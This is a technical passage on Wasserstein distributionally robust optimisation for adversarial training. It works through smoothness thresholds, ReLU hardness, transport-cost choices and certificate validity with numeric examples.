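Both terms diverge as γ falls to L. (Sinha and colleagues state the result for γ ≥ L, but the formula divides by zero at γ = L.) Near this threshold, the number of training steps needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/(γ − L), and so does the number of ascent steps within each training step. Halving γ − L therefore multiplies the total work by about four, not counting the work added by the smaller ε that the second term requires. The bound on how far the maximiser moves per unit change in the parameters, L_zθ/(γ − L), also diverges.

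The theorem also assumes that the parameters can take any real values and that one set of smoothness constants holds for all of them. Logistic regression violates the second assumption because its curvature grows with ‖θ‖². To apply the theorem to a real training run, one must also assume that the weights stay in a region where a single L is valid.

### Concave in the input, convex in the parameters

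Concavity of the loss in the input makes the adversary's problem easy. It neither implies nor requires convexity in the parameters θ, which makes the trainer's problem easy. If the loss is convex in θ at every data point, the surrogate is convex in θ at every penalty, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Logistic regression is an example, although its loss is convex, not concave, in the input. If γ also exceeds L, then, as Sinha and colleagues note, known methods solve the whole problem at a rate of 1/√T, and the solution is a global minimum. A smooth neural network can satisfy only the condition on the input, so the theorem above gives a guarantee only for stationary points.

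Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, make the opposite assumptions: the loss is convex in the decision, which corresponds to θ, but need not be concave in the data. Their dual objective is jointly convex in the decision and the multiplier, but convexity in the parameters doesn't make the surrogate easier to evaluate, and they have to replace the inner maximum with a smooth approximation.

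### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit with input u outputs max(0, u). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so the gradient of a network built from such units jumps too, and in general no finite L exists.

Raising γ does not fix this. Take the loss max(0, z) and a data point at −a, just below the kink. The slope there is zero, so gradient ascent never moves and reports a surrogate of 0. A jump to 1/γ − a would give a loss of 1/γ − a at a penalty of 1/(2γ), which leaves the adversary ahead by 1/(2γ) − a whenever a is less than 1/(2γ). At γ = 100 this affects points within 0.005 of the kink. A higher penalty makes the band narrower and the error smaller, but neither disappears at any finite penalty. (Kinks that bend downwards are harmless, since −max(0, z) is concave. Networks with positive and negative weights usually have both sorts.)

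Sinha and colleagues show that maximising the loss of a ReLU network is NP-hard when the adversary may change each input coordinate within fixed limits, so that the allowed perturbations form a box. They credit the core of the argument to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on verifying neural networks. The argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. One can build a ReLU network and a box such that answering 3-SAT amounts to checking whether any perturbation raises the loss to a given level b. An algorithm that finds the maximum loss would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

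Sinha and colleagues also cite this lemma for the hardness of the penalised maximum φ_γ, although the lemma has a box constraint and no transport penalty. Smoothness alone would not remove the difficulty either. The function log(1 + e^(ku))/k is smooth and approaches max(0, u) as k grows, but its maximum curvature is k/4. A smooth network can therefore approximate a hard ReLU network arbitrarily closely, but with a very large L. The inner problem becomes easy only when the penalty exceeds that L.

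### Smooth activations and the Hessian check

Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing ReLU with a smooth activation such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU). Standard ELU outputs u for positive u and e^u − 1 for negative u. The two branches meet at zero with the same slope, and the slope never changes by more than u does. The curvature of a whole network still depends on its weights. A single ELU unit with input weight w and output weight a has curvature up to |a|w², so doubling both weights multiplies the bound by eight.

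They compared the two activations on synthetic points in the plane, labelled by whether each lay inside or outside a circle, with an empty ring separating the classes. The network had hidden layers of four and two units, and γ was 2. WRM produced a decision boundary symmetric about the centre with ELU and a lopsided one with ReLU, which they attributed to the missing guarantee. The evidence is weak because the activation also affects which boundaries a network can produce, and a ReLU network this small can only produce a boundary made of a few straight pieces.

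A useful value of L is hard to obtain for a large network. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate test that computes the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input at each training point. The inner objective is concave at that point if the largest eigenvalue is below γ, or below 2γ when the transport cost is the full squared distance. Most but not all MNIST training points passed at the penalty used in the main experiment.

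This check is much weaker than a global bound on L, since it measures curvature where the ascent starts and the maximum may lie elsewhere. Suppose the loss is a smooth step, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(z − 2))), with a data point at 0 and the decision boundary at 2. The curvature at the data point is about 0.0000002, so the check passes at γ = 0.2, even though the curvature reaches 9.6 near the boundary. The slope at the data point is smaller still, so gradient ascent barely moves and returns a surrogate near zero. But moving to 2.3 raises the loss to 0.95 at a penalty of 0.53, so the true surrogate is about 0.42.

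A global bound on the curvature is stronger than necessary. If the loss lies between 0 and M, a move longer than √(2M/γ) has a penalty greater than M, so it always gives a lower penalised objective than not moving. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian therefore only needs to stay below γ within the ball of that radius around the data point. In the example at γ = 1, the radius is 1.41 and the curvature inside the ball stays below 0.3, so gradient ascent finds the true surrogate even though γ is far below L. At γ = 0.2, the radius is 3.16 and the ball contains the boundary. For images, the ball has thousands of dimensions, and computing the Hessian at a few points would not prove that the condition holds throughout it.

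### Exact solutions for simpler models

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain exact reformulations under a different condition, that the loss is the maximum of finitely many pieces, each concave in the input. The maximum over pieces and the maximum over inputs can be swapped, so one can solve a separate problem for each piece and keep the largest value. Each problem is concave for every γ ≥ 0, so γ does not have to exceed a threshold. The swap works for half the squared distance as well as for the norms in their theorem. The loss max(0, z) consists of the linear pieces 0 and z, and solving for each separately finds the jump that gradient ascent missed.

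In principle this covers a ReLU network with a piecewise linear loss, because every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of finitely many concave ones. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with network size, so the exact reformulation may be far too large to write down. For general losses, Villuendas and colleagues still concluded in 2026 that the inner supremum "cannot be easily tackled" without structural assumptions on the loss and on the set of possible data.

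Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study models whose loss is a convex function ℓ of a weighted sum β·x, as in linear and logistic regression. For any given change in β·x, the transport cost is lowest when x moves in one particular direction, which is the direction of β if the cost is Euclidean. The inner maximisation over all input coordinates therefore reduces to a search along a line.

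For such models they identify two thresholds for γ. Converted to half the squared distance, the higher one is M‖β‖², where M bounds the second derivative of ℓ. This is the familiar L, since the curvature of the loss in x is at most M‖β‖². Above it, the worst-case distribution is unique. The lower threshold is 2κ‖β‖², where κ is the smallest number for which ℓ(u) grows no faster than κu². Below it, the surrogate is infinite. The two thresholds coincide for the quadratic loss. For the logistic loss, which grows only linearly, they are 0 and ‖β‖²/4, and between them the surrogate is finite but the inner maximisation may have several local maxima. A fine grid can handle this in one dimension, but not in the thousands of dimensions of an image.

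If ℓ is convex and grows at most quadratically, the dual objective is jointly convex in β and the multiplier at every radius. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for small radii and under further conditions, it is also strongly convex near the solution. Stochastic gradient descent then comes within ε of the minimum value in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² when the objective is convex and smooth but not strongly convex. Both results concern the global minimum, whereas the theorem for networks guarantees only a stationary point.

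The robust problem can even be easier than the ordinary one. Least-squares regression with fewer examples than coordinates has no unique solution in general, but its robust version is strongly convex near the optimum. Blanchet and colleagues argue that the restriction to small radii is mild in data-driven applications, where the radius usually shrinks as the sample grows. This argument does not apply to tampering, because an attacker's budget need not shrink as the training set grows.

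Sinha and colleagues use a fixed penalty, but for small radii the best multiplier grows like 1/δ. The best penalties for the linear and quadratic losses both agree with that scaling. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that scaling the penalty this way could also improve performance for more general losses, which they leave to future work.

Concavity in the data also makes a more recent family of relaxations exact in the limit. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025), the adversary picks one distribution from a Wasserstein ball, and the loss depends on N independent draws from it. The set of such joint distributions is not convex, and placing an ordinary Wasserstein ball around it gives an upper bound that can be loose. In one example, the data all lie at 0 and the loss on two draws is ½(x₁ − x₂)². If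 the average squared move is at most r, the worst case is r. The ordinary ball gives 2r because it also allows dependent draws that always move in opposite directions. Kharitenko and colleagues construct successively tighter convex relaxations and prove that the gap vanishes in the limit if the loss is concave in the data. If the loss is also convex in the decision, the solutions of the relaxed problems, where they exist, converge to solutions of the original.

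### Keeping the radius and the concavity

Fixing the penalty above L makes the inner maximisation concave, but the radius can then no longer be chosen. Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, keep both concavity and the choice of radius when they evaluate a model that is already trained. They study matrix-valued data whose perturbations follow a few row and column patterns, with unrestricted perturbations as a special case.

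Subtracting a quadratic term from the loss makes it concave. When the transport cost is half the squared distance, the correction subtracts L times that cost at each data point and adds Lρ to the total. The average transport cost of any adversary within the budget is at most ρ, so the correction never lowers the objective for such an adversary, and the maximum of the corrected problem is an upper bound on V(ρ). Projected gradient ascent solves the corrected problem with an error that shrinks like 1/n after n steps. Each step also gives an interval that contains the true worst-case risk, with a lower end from an attack within the budget and an upper end from the corrected problem.

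Zhu and colleagues prove that this bound equals the minimum of the dual over penalties γ ≥ L, whereas the exact value is the minimum over all γ ≥ 0. The bound is therefore tight if the best penalty is at least L, as with the quadratic loss. If the best penalty is strictly greater than L, ascent converges to a worst-case distribution at a geometric rate.

When the best penalty is below L, the bound still holds but is no longer tight. An example is the loss 1 − cos z, for which L = 1, with all the data at 0. For δ up to π, moving every point by δ is the worst case, so the worst-case risk is 1 − cos δ and the best penalty is sin δ/δ, which is below 1. The corrected bound is δ²/2. It gives 0.5 at δ = 1, where the true value is 0.46, and 2 at δ = 2, where the true value is 1.42. At δ = π it gives 4.93, but the loss never exceeds 2.

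## How the choice of transport cost changes the guarantee

The transport cost determines which changes a certificate protects against. Half the squared Euclidean distance suits gradient ascent, but it may describe the actual threat poorly. An attacker might change every pixel slightly or cover a corner of the photograph, and a careless annotator might swap a few labels; each of these calls for a different cost. For any cost, the worst-case risk has to be finite, the inner maximisation should become concave at some penalty, and the ball should contain the shifts that matter, but these aims often conflict.

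### Losses that outgrow the cost

Put all the data at 0 on the real line and let the loss be z². An adversary with a p-Wasserstein budget of δ can move a share s of the mass to distance r as long as s · r^p ≤ δ^p. The largest affordable share is therefore (δ/r)^p, and it produces an expected loss of

(δ/r)^p · r² = δ^p · r^(2−p).

If p is below 2, this has no upper limit. The share vanishes as r grows, but the loss grows faster. For p = 1 and δ = 0.1:

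| Distance r | Share of mass moved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

When p < 2, the expected loss diverges for every positive budget δ, so shrinking the budget doesn't help. In the dual, z² − γ|z|^p is unbounded above for every γ, so no penalty gives a finite surrogate. At p = 2, the expected loss is δ² however far the mass moves.

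Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, prove the general rule. If the reference distribution has a finite p-th moment, the worst-case risk is finite exactly when the loss at z is at most C(1 + d(z, z₀)^p) for some constant C and some point z₀. They prove that the condition is necessary by sending a vanishing share of the mass ever farther, as in the table. It is sufficient because all distributions in the ball share a common bound on their p-th moments. (According to *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), the formal definition of a loss's growth rate goes back to Gao and Kleywegt.)

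The rule matters most in regression. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study the squared loss (β·x − y)² and exclude orders below 2 for this reason. When only the inputs can move, they find that the worst-case risk at p = 2 is (R + δ‖β‖\*)², where R is the root-mean-square residual and ‖·‖\* is the dual of the norm used to measure the moves. At p = ∞ it is the average of (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖\*)² over the residuals rᵢ, which is the pointwise adversarial loss. Suppose there are two data points, with residuals 0 and 2, and δ‖β‖\* = 1. The pointwise adversary achieves (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The adversary of order 2 achieves (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83 by using its whole budget on the point with the larger residual.

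At order 1, the loss must grow even more slowly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) assumes a convex Lipschitz loss and calls the Lipschitz assumption mild, since any loss with superlinear growth has infinite worst-case risk at every positive radius. For a convex function of one variable, linear growth is equivalent to bounded slope, so the assumption excludes no useful losses. A nonconvex loss can have unbounded slope without growing faster than linearly. For example, sin(z²) has unbounded slope but never exceeds 1. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) therefore requires only that some Lipschitz function lie above the loss.

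Image classifiers usually pass this test because cross-entropy grows at most linearly in the input for networks of linear layers with ReLU or ELU units. Pixel values also have a limited range.

A finite worst-case risk may still have no worst-case distribution. Suppose all the data are at 0, the loss is z²/(1 + |z|), and the transport cost is the distance |z|. With a transport budget of δ, moving a share δ/r of the data to distance r gives an expected loss of δ · r/(1 + r), which approaches δ without reaching it. The fixed-penalty relaxation is useless here, because the adversary leaves the data at 0 when γ is 1 or more and moves it arbitrarily far when γ is lower. Yue and colleagues show that a worst-case distribution exists if the loss grows like a power of distance lower than p, the exponent in the transport cost. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport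 Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also treats p = 1 as the delicate case, since the loss and the cost can then both grow linearly.

### Curvature of the common norms

Write v for the displacement z − z₀ and ‖v‖_q for the q-norm, (Σ|vᵢ|^q)^(1/q), so that p can remain the order of the Wasserstein distance. The plain norm ‖v‖ rises at a constant rate along any ray from the data point. Subtracting γ‖v‖ therefore adds no downward curvature in that direction, and any upward curvature of the loss survives at every penalty. (A penalty above the loss's Lipschitz constant works differently, by making every move unprofitable.)

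Squaring the norm helps if q lies between 1 and 2. When no coordinate of v is zero, the second derivative of ½‖v‖_q² in a direction u is

(q − 1) Σᵢ (‖v‖_q / |vᵢ|)^(2−q) uᵢ²

plus a term that is never negative. No |vᵢ| exceeds ‖v‖_q, so every factor in the sum is at least 1, and the second derivative is at least (q − 1)‖u‖₂². Zero coordinates only add curvature. The cost is thus (q − 1)-strongly convex in the Euclidean sense, and a penalty above L/(q − 1) makes the inner problem concave.

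| Transport cost | Guaranteed curvature | Penalty that ensures concavity |
|---|---|---|
| ‖v‖₂ | 0 | none |
| ½‖v‖₁² | 0 | none |
| ½‖v‖_q², q = 1.1 | 0.1 | above 10L |
| ½‖v‖_q², q = 1.5 | 0.5 | above 2L |
| ½‖v‖₂² | 1 | above L |
| ½‖v‖_q², q > 2, including q = ∞ | 0 | none |

Sinha and colleagues say they typically use squared q-norms with q ≥ 1, but their convergence theorem covers only part of that family. At q = 1, the cost stays the same when one coordinate shrinks and another grows by the same amount. For finite q above 2, the factor in the sum becomes (|vᵢ|/‖v‖_q)^(q−2), which is zero for any coordinate that has not moved.

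The maximum norm, q = ∞, is the most common choice for image attacks, but its square is flat in some directions. Once one pixel has moved by 0.1, every other pixel can move by up to 0.1 without increasing the transport cost. Take the loss z₁ + z₂²/2, for which L = 1, with a data point at the origin. Under half the squared Euclidean distance, any γ above 1 gives a single maximiser at (1/γ, 0). Under half the squared maximum norm, an adversary that moves z₁ by r can also move z₂ by r in either direction at the same transport cost, so there are two maximisers, (r, r) and (r, −r), with r = 1/(γ − 1). Raising γ brings them closer together but never merges them. Gradient ascent from the origin stays on the line z₂ = 0, where the slope in z₂ is zero, and at γ = 2 it gives a surrogate value of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

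Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence theorem lapses for this cost. Ordinary gradient ascent is also slow, because the gradient of the squared maximum norm is non-zero only for the pixels that have moved farthest, so each step accounts for the penalty in just a few coordinates. They replace it with a proximal algorithm that alternates two steps. With the full squared norm as the cost, it

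1. takes a gradient step of size η that raises the loss, which leads to a point w;
2. moves to the point z that minimises ηγ‖z − z₀‖_∞² + ½‖z − w‖₂².

Step 2 clips every pixel's displacement at a common level b, which solves

2ηγb = Σᵢ max(0, |wᵢ − z₀ᵢ| − b).

Sorting the displacements is enough to find b. If 2ηγ = 1 and the displacements are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then b ≈ 0.267 and the clipped displacements are 0.267, 0.267 and 0.1. The paper's stated formula for b has an error in the denominator, but the last line of the proof gives the correct one. The standard projected-gradient attack also clips, but at a fixed radius ε, while b depends on the penalty and on how far the pixels have moved. The clipping is exact, but the loss keeps its upward curvature wherever the cost is flat, so the algorithm can stop at a local maximum and the surrogate it reports is not a certificate.

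### What a Euclidean guarantee covers in the maximum norm

One can also convert a Euclidean guarantee into one that limits the change in each coordinate, without changing the cost. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √m · ε, where m is the number of coordinates. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √m is 28. Sinha and colleagues report an average Euclidean norm of 9.21 for these images, which is their average distance from a completely black image.

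| Largest change per pixel | Euclidean radius needed | Radius as a share of 9.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 91% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and attacks on MNIST commonly change each pixel by up to 0.3. A Euclidean ball large enough to contain all such perturbations would let the adversary blank out many digits, so no classifier could have a low worst-case risk over that ball.

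The conversion also works for distributions. Half the squared Euclidean distance is at most m times half the squared maximum norm, so the worst-case risk under the maximum norm at radius ρ is at most the Euclidean worst-case risk at radius mρ. The surrogate for the maximum norm at penalty γ is also at most the Euclidean surrogate at penalty γ/m. For MNIST, m is 784, so the Euclidean problem at penalty γ/m is concave if γ exceeds 784L. Its solution then gives a true upper bound on the maximum-norm surrogate, unlike the output of the proximal algorithm.

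This bound may be loose. For a linear loss a·z, a maximum-norm adversary of radius ε can raise the loss by ε‖a‖₁, while a Euclidean adversary of radius √m · ε can raise it by √m · ε‖a‖₂. The two increases are equal if all the weights have the same size, but if the loss depends on a single pixel, the Euclidean bound is √m = 28 times too large.

No strongly convex cost avoids the factor of m. Every 1-strongly convex cost satisfies c(z, z₀) ≥ ½‖z − z₀‖₂², because the cost is zero and at its minimum at z₀. Changing all 784 pixels by ε therefore has a transport cost of at least 392ε², compared with ½ε² under the maximum norm. Half the squared Euclidean distance is the smallest 1-strongly convex cost, so it allows the strongest adversary at any given radius.

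Smaller values of q cover even less of this threat, since at q = 1.5 the conversion factor for 784 pixels rises from 28 to about 85. Such costs are better suited to modelling an attacker who concentrates on a few pixels, because changing a single pixel costs the same for every q, while spreading the change costs more when q is small. Sinha and colleagues defend their Euclidean cost similarly, arguing that in most scenarios it is reasonable to defend against weaker adversaries that perturb influential features more.

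### Labels and forbidden changes

Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing a label, so every distribution in the ball has the same label frequencies as the reference distribution. The guarantee therefore covers altered inputs but not annotation errors or changes in class frequency, such as a disease becoming more common.

With a finite price κ for changing a label, the surrogate becomes the largest of several maxima, one for each label:

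φ_γ(x₀, y₀) = max over y of { sup over x of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − γc_x(x, x₀)] − γκ · 1{y ≠ y₀} },

where c_x is the cost of moving the input and 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each inner problem remains concave if γ exceeds L and L bounds the curvature under every label. A finite label price therefore multiplies the computation by the number of labels but preserves concavity.

Allowing the adversary to flip labels at a finite transport cost κ changes which data points are most exposed. In logistic regression, flipping the label of a correctly classified point raises the loss by |θ·x|, the magnitude of the predicted log-odds, so the adversary starts with the points the model classifies most confidently. With a budget of ρ = 0.5 and κ = 10, it can flip 5% of the labels. If κ is too low, training will discourage confident predictions even when the labels are right.

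*TPO* (2026) is a recent application to direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers and people's preferences between them. It combines a transport cost on prompts with a label-flip cost. The groups in the data have no natural geometry, so for the mixture of groups *TPO* sets the cost of any change of group to 1. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in group shares. For example, the distance between shares of 50% and 50% and shares of 60% and 40% is 0.1.

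Infinite costs can also confine the adversary to part of the input. Sinha and colleagues mention attacks on a small fixed region of an image, which one models by assigning infinite cost to changes elsewhere. This restriction can lower the penalty needed for concavity but never raise it, because only the curvature in the permitted coordinates matters. It also shrinks the factor for converting between the Euclidean and maximum norms. For a patch of 7 × 7 pixels the factor is 7, so a Euclidean radius of 2.1 covers changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

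The guarantee does not hold outside the region. If the attacker can choose where to put the patch, training requires solving a separate problem for each position and keeping the largest value. A 7 × 7 patch has 484 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image. Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 is simpler because the set of allowed images is convex, so the inner problem stays concave and gradient ascent needs only an extra projection step.

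### Costs learned from the data

A Mahalanobis cost weights each direction separately. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance is ½(x − x′)ᵀΛ(x − x′), where Λ is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Its strong-convexity constant is Λ's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, so a penalty above L/λ_min is enough for concavity. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits the Euclidean guarantee, because a Mahalanobis radius of δ covers every perturbation only up to Euclidean length δ/√λ_max.

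Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) learn Λ from labelled data in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They minimise the total squared distance between neighbouring points with the same label, while keeping the total between points with different labels above a fixed level. The resulting transport cost is higher along directions that separate the classes than along uninformative ones.

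In linear regression, the worst-case risk has a closed form that includes the dual of the norm used in the transport cost. The dual of the Mahalanobis norm is √(βᵀΛ⁻¹β), so if Λ is diagonal with entries 4 and ¼, the penalty is δ√(β₁²/4 + 4β₂²). Compared with the Euclidean cost, the coefficient of the informative first input counts half as much and that of the uninformative second input counts double. The choice of cost therefore affects how heavily the model relies on each input. Blanchet and colleagues show that a suitably weighted norm recovers an adaptive form of ridge regression, and they report better results than standard estimators on several data sets.

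These transport costs are the wrong way round for protection against tampering, because an attacker who wants to change the prediction will alter the informative input, where the guarantee shrinks to moves of δ/2.

The learning problem can also assign zero transport cost to some directions. Suppose pairs with the same label have total squared differences of 1 in each of two inputs, and pairs with different labels have totals of 4 and 1, with no correlation between the inputs. Putting all the weight on the first input minimizes the weighted total within classes while keeping the total between classes at 1, which gives Λ the diagonal entries ¼ and 0. The adversary can then change the second input without limit, so the worst-case risk under logistic or squared loss is infinite unless the model ignores that input. In higher dimensions, the learning problem also has a solution in which Λ assigns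 a positive transport cost to only one direction, because the objective is linear and there is a single linear constraint. Such a Λ also violates Blanchet and colleagues' requirement that only staying in place have zero transport cost. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Λ would fix this, and *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* requires all the eigenvalues to be positive. A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), chooses Λ with a robust version of the learning problem.

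The transport cost can depend on location as well as direction. For a single numerical outcome y, *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the cost |S(y) − S(y′)|, where S is an increasing function. Moving y by a small amount h has a transport cost of about S′(y)|h|, so the same change has a higher cost where S is steeper.

### Distances between features

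Pixel distance is a poor measure of many natural shifts, since a photograph and a sketch of the same object may differ in almost every pixel. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018), by Volpi and colleagues, therefore measures the transport cost between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and assigns an infinite cost to changing the label. The aim is to train on fictitious data that resemble realistic changes of domain.

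A feature-space cost can also make the inner problem easier. Let g(x) be the feature vector of image x, and let W be the weight matrix that turns features into class scores. Cross-entropy, as a function of the feature vector, has curvature of at most ‖W‖²/2, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. If the cost is half the squared feature distance, a penalty above ‖W‖²/2 makes the maximisation over all feature vectors concave, even if the earlier layers use ReLU. The result is an upper bound on the surrogate, but it may be loose because the maximising vector may not correspond to any image. Gradient ascent over the pixels has no such guarantee, since the feature distance need not be convex in the pixels.

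Blanchet and colleagues, who also consider costs in a feature space, require the feature map to send different inputs to different features, so that every move has a positive cost. A classifier's last hidden layer usually violates this requirement, but the resulting zero-cost moves do not raise the worst-case risk, because two images with the same features also have the same loss.

Measuring transport cost in feature space also weakens the guarantee in input space, which is the more serious loss. If a pixel change of length r can move the features by up to Kr, a feature radius of δ is only certain to cover pixel changes of length up to δ/K, which is 0.02 when K = 50 and δ = 1. An adversarial example changes the pixels slightly but the features a lot, so its transport cost in feature space is high and the guarantee may not cover it.

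The measure also changes with the model. In a ReLU network, multiplying the last hidden layer's output by 10 and dividing W by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. However, every squared feature distance becomes 100 times as large, so the worst-case risk at a fixed radius falls. Feature-space radii for two networks are therefore not comparable unless one fixes the scale of the features.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) argues that the feature-space constraint keeps the generated images too close to the originals, and uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to relax the constraint and encourage larger shifts. This may help with unfamiliar domains, but it moves the method further from a guarantee at a stated radius.

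### A cost that recovers standard adversarial training

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) introduces a transport cost that makes several standard methods special cases of its framework. These include the pointwise training of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for the difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. MART is similar but gives more weight to images for which the model gives the correct label a low probability.

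Since TRADES and MART compare the perturbed image with the clean one, Bui and colleagues give the adversary two copies of each image. A data point becomes a triple (x, x, y), and moving it to (x′, x″, y′) costs

c_X(x, x′) + ∞ · c_X(x, x″) + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y′},

where c_X is a distance between images and ∞ · 0 counts as 0. The infinite terms freeze the second copy and the label, so the adversary can change only the first copy.

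To recover the pointwise methods, Bui and colleagues also make c_X infinite for moves longer than ε and set the average budget to ε. No permitted move costs more than ε, so the average budget adds no constraint and the best penalty in the dual is zero. This leaves the pointwise version of each method. They prove a duality theorem for this cost because it can be infinite.

The cost used for training softens the limit at ε. A move of length r beyond ε costs ε + (r − ε)/τ, so a smaller τ makes the cost rise more steeply. For the ten points at distance 2 from the decision boundary, with ε = 1 and an average budget of 1, moving a point across the boundary costs 1 + 1/τ. The worst-case risk is 0.5 at τ = 1, 0.33 at τ = 0.5 and 0.09 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the pointwise value of zero as τ shrinks. Every pointwise attack of size ε stays within the budget for any τ, so the worst-case risk is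 never below the pointwise adversarial loss at ε.

With this cost, the guarantee stays in input space, but concavity is lost. Inside the ball, the cost is a plain distance, which adds no curvature along rays from the image, so neither the convergence theorem nor a computable certificate carries over. Like WRM, the algorithm runs gradient ascent without a projection step, but it adjusts the penalty during training.

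On CIFAR-10, the softened versions modestly improved accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of strong pointwise attacks. It rose from 42.5% to 44.8% for pointwise training, from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES, and from 48.2% to 49.1% for MART. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 86.4% for pointwise training, rose from 80.8% to 84.4% for TRADES, and fell from 81.9% to 80.1% for MART.

The gains on MNIST were much larger once the attack exceeded the training radius of 0.3. Under a projected-gradient attack with radius 0.4, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 94.5% for TRADES and from 2.3% to 22.3% for pointwise training. The softened boundary lets training examples leave the ball, which may explain part of the gains. But most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network that learns to round them can undo almost any change below 0.5. This defence would not work for photographs.

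## Where the fixed-penalty relaxation fails for large perturbations

The best penalty for a radius ρ is the slope of V at ρ. Since V is concave, this slope falls as ρ grows, and for many losses it eventually drops below the smoothness constant L. While the best penalty is above L, the inner problem is concave and the certificate can be exact. For this method, a radius is large once the slope is L or less. A penalty above L then still gives a valid upper bound, but not the tightest one, and the best penalty no longer guarantees a concave inner problem.

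Whether a perturbation is large under this definition depends on the loss, the data and the current parameters, not on whether a person would notice it. A change of 0.1 per pixel can therefore be small for one network and large for another.

### How far a point moves

At a maximiser z* the gradient of ℓ(z) − ½γ‖z − z₀‖² is zero, so ∇ℓ(z*) = γ(z* − z₀). Let r = ‖z* − z₀‖ be the distance moved and G = ‖∇ℓ(z₀)‖ the steepness of the loss at the clean data point. The gradient changes by at most Lr between z₀ and z*, so its length at z* lies between G − Lr and G + Lr. That length is also γr, and solving the two inequalities for r gives

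G/(γ + L) ≤ r ≤ G/(γ − L).

The upper bound requires γ > L, while the lower bound holds at any penalty for which a maximiser exists. Neither bound can be improved in general, since the loss Lz²/2 attains the upper bound and the loss −Lz²/2 attains the lower one.

At γ = 2L, for example, a point moves between G/(3L) and G/L, so G/L is the natural unit of length. This gives two rules of thumb for a whole data set. Let Ḡ be the root mean square of G over the data. As γ falls towards L, the adversary's 2-Wasserstein radius rises to at least Ḡ/(2L), so every smaller radius is inside the guaranteed range. If the slope of the loss never exceeds K, then γr ≤ K for every point, so every 2-Wasserstein radius above K/L is large.

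Training tends to shrink G/L. Take logistic regression with every data point on the correct side of the decision boundary, at distance 1 from it. Doubling the weights leaves the boundary where it was and makes the model more confident:

| Length of θ | G | L | G/L | Guarantee covers 2-Wasserstein radii below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.238 | 1 | 0.238 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The guarantee extends to perturbations that reach the boundary with the smaller weights, but covers only a fiftieth of that distance with the larger ones. Adversarial training also reduces G. Sinha and colleagues found that their WRM models resisted attacks by having smaller gradients near the data. Unless L falls as fast as G, a more robust model therefore has a shorter guaranteed range.

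*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the penalties used in practice for neural networks are far below the threshold. Computing even a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and bounding its curvature is generally no easier. The paper cites upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the order of a million for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. A penalty high enough to ensure concavity keeps the perturbed points so close to the data that the robust objective approaches the ordinary one. In the paper's words, "the very condition that makes the problem tractable undermines its robustness". The argument rests partly on loose bounds, and a network's true L may be much lower than anyone can prove, but without a bound on L, a trainer cannot tell which penalties are high enough.

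### A false certificate

The loss 1 − cos z on the real line has L = 1 and K = 1. Put all the data at π/2, where the slope is 1. The adversary moves each point by the r that solves cos r = γr:

| Penalty γ | Distance moved | Achieved radius ρ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 1.030 | 0.530 |

The guarantee covers radii below 0.273. At γ = 0.5 the inner objective is no longer concave everywhere, but its maximiser is still its only stationary point, so gradient ascent finds it. Ascent from π/2 reaches the true maximum at every positive penalty, because the loss rises from there to its peak at π and no other peak is closer to π/2. The condition γ > L is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

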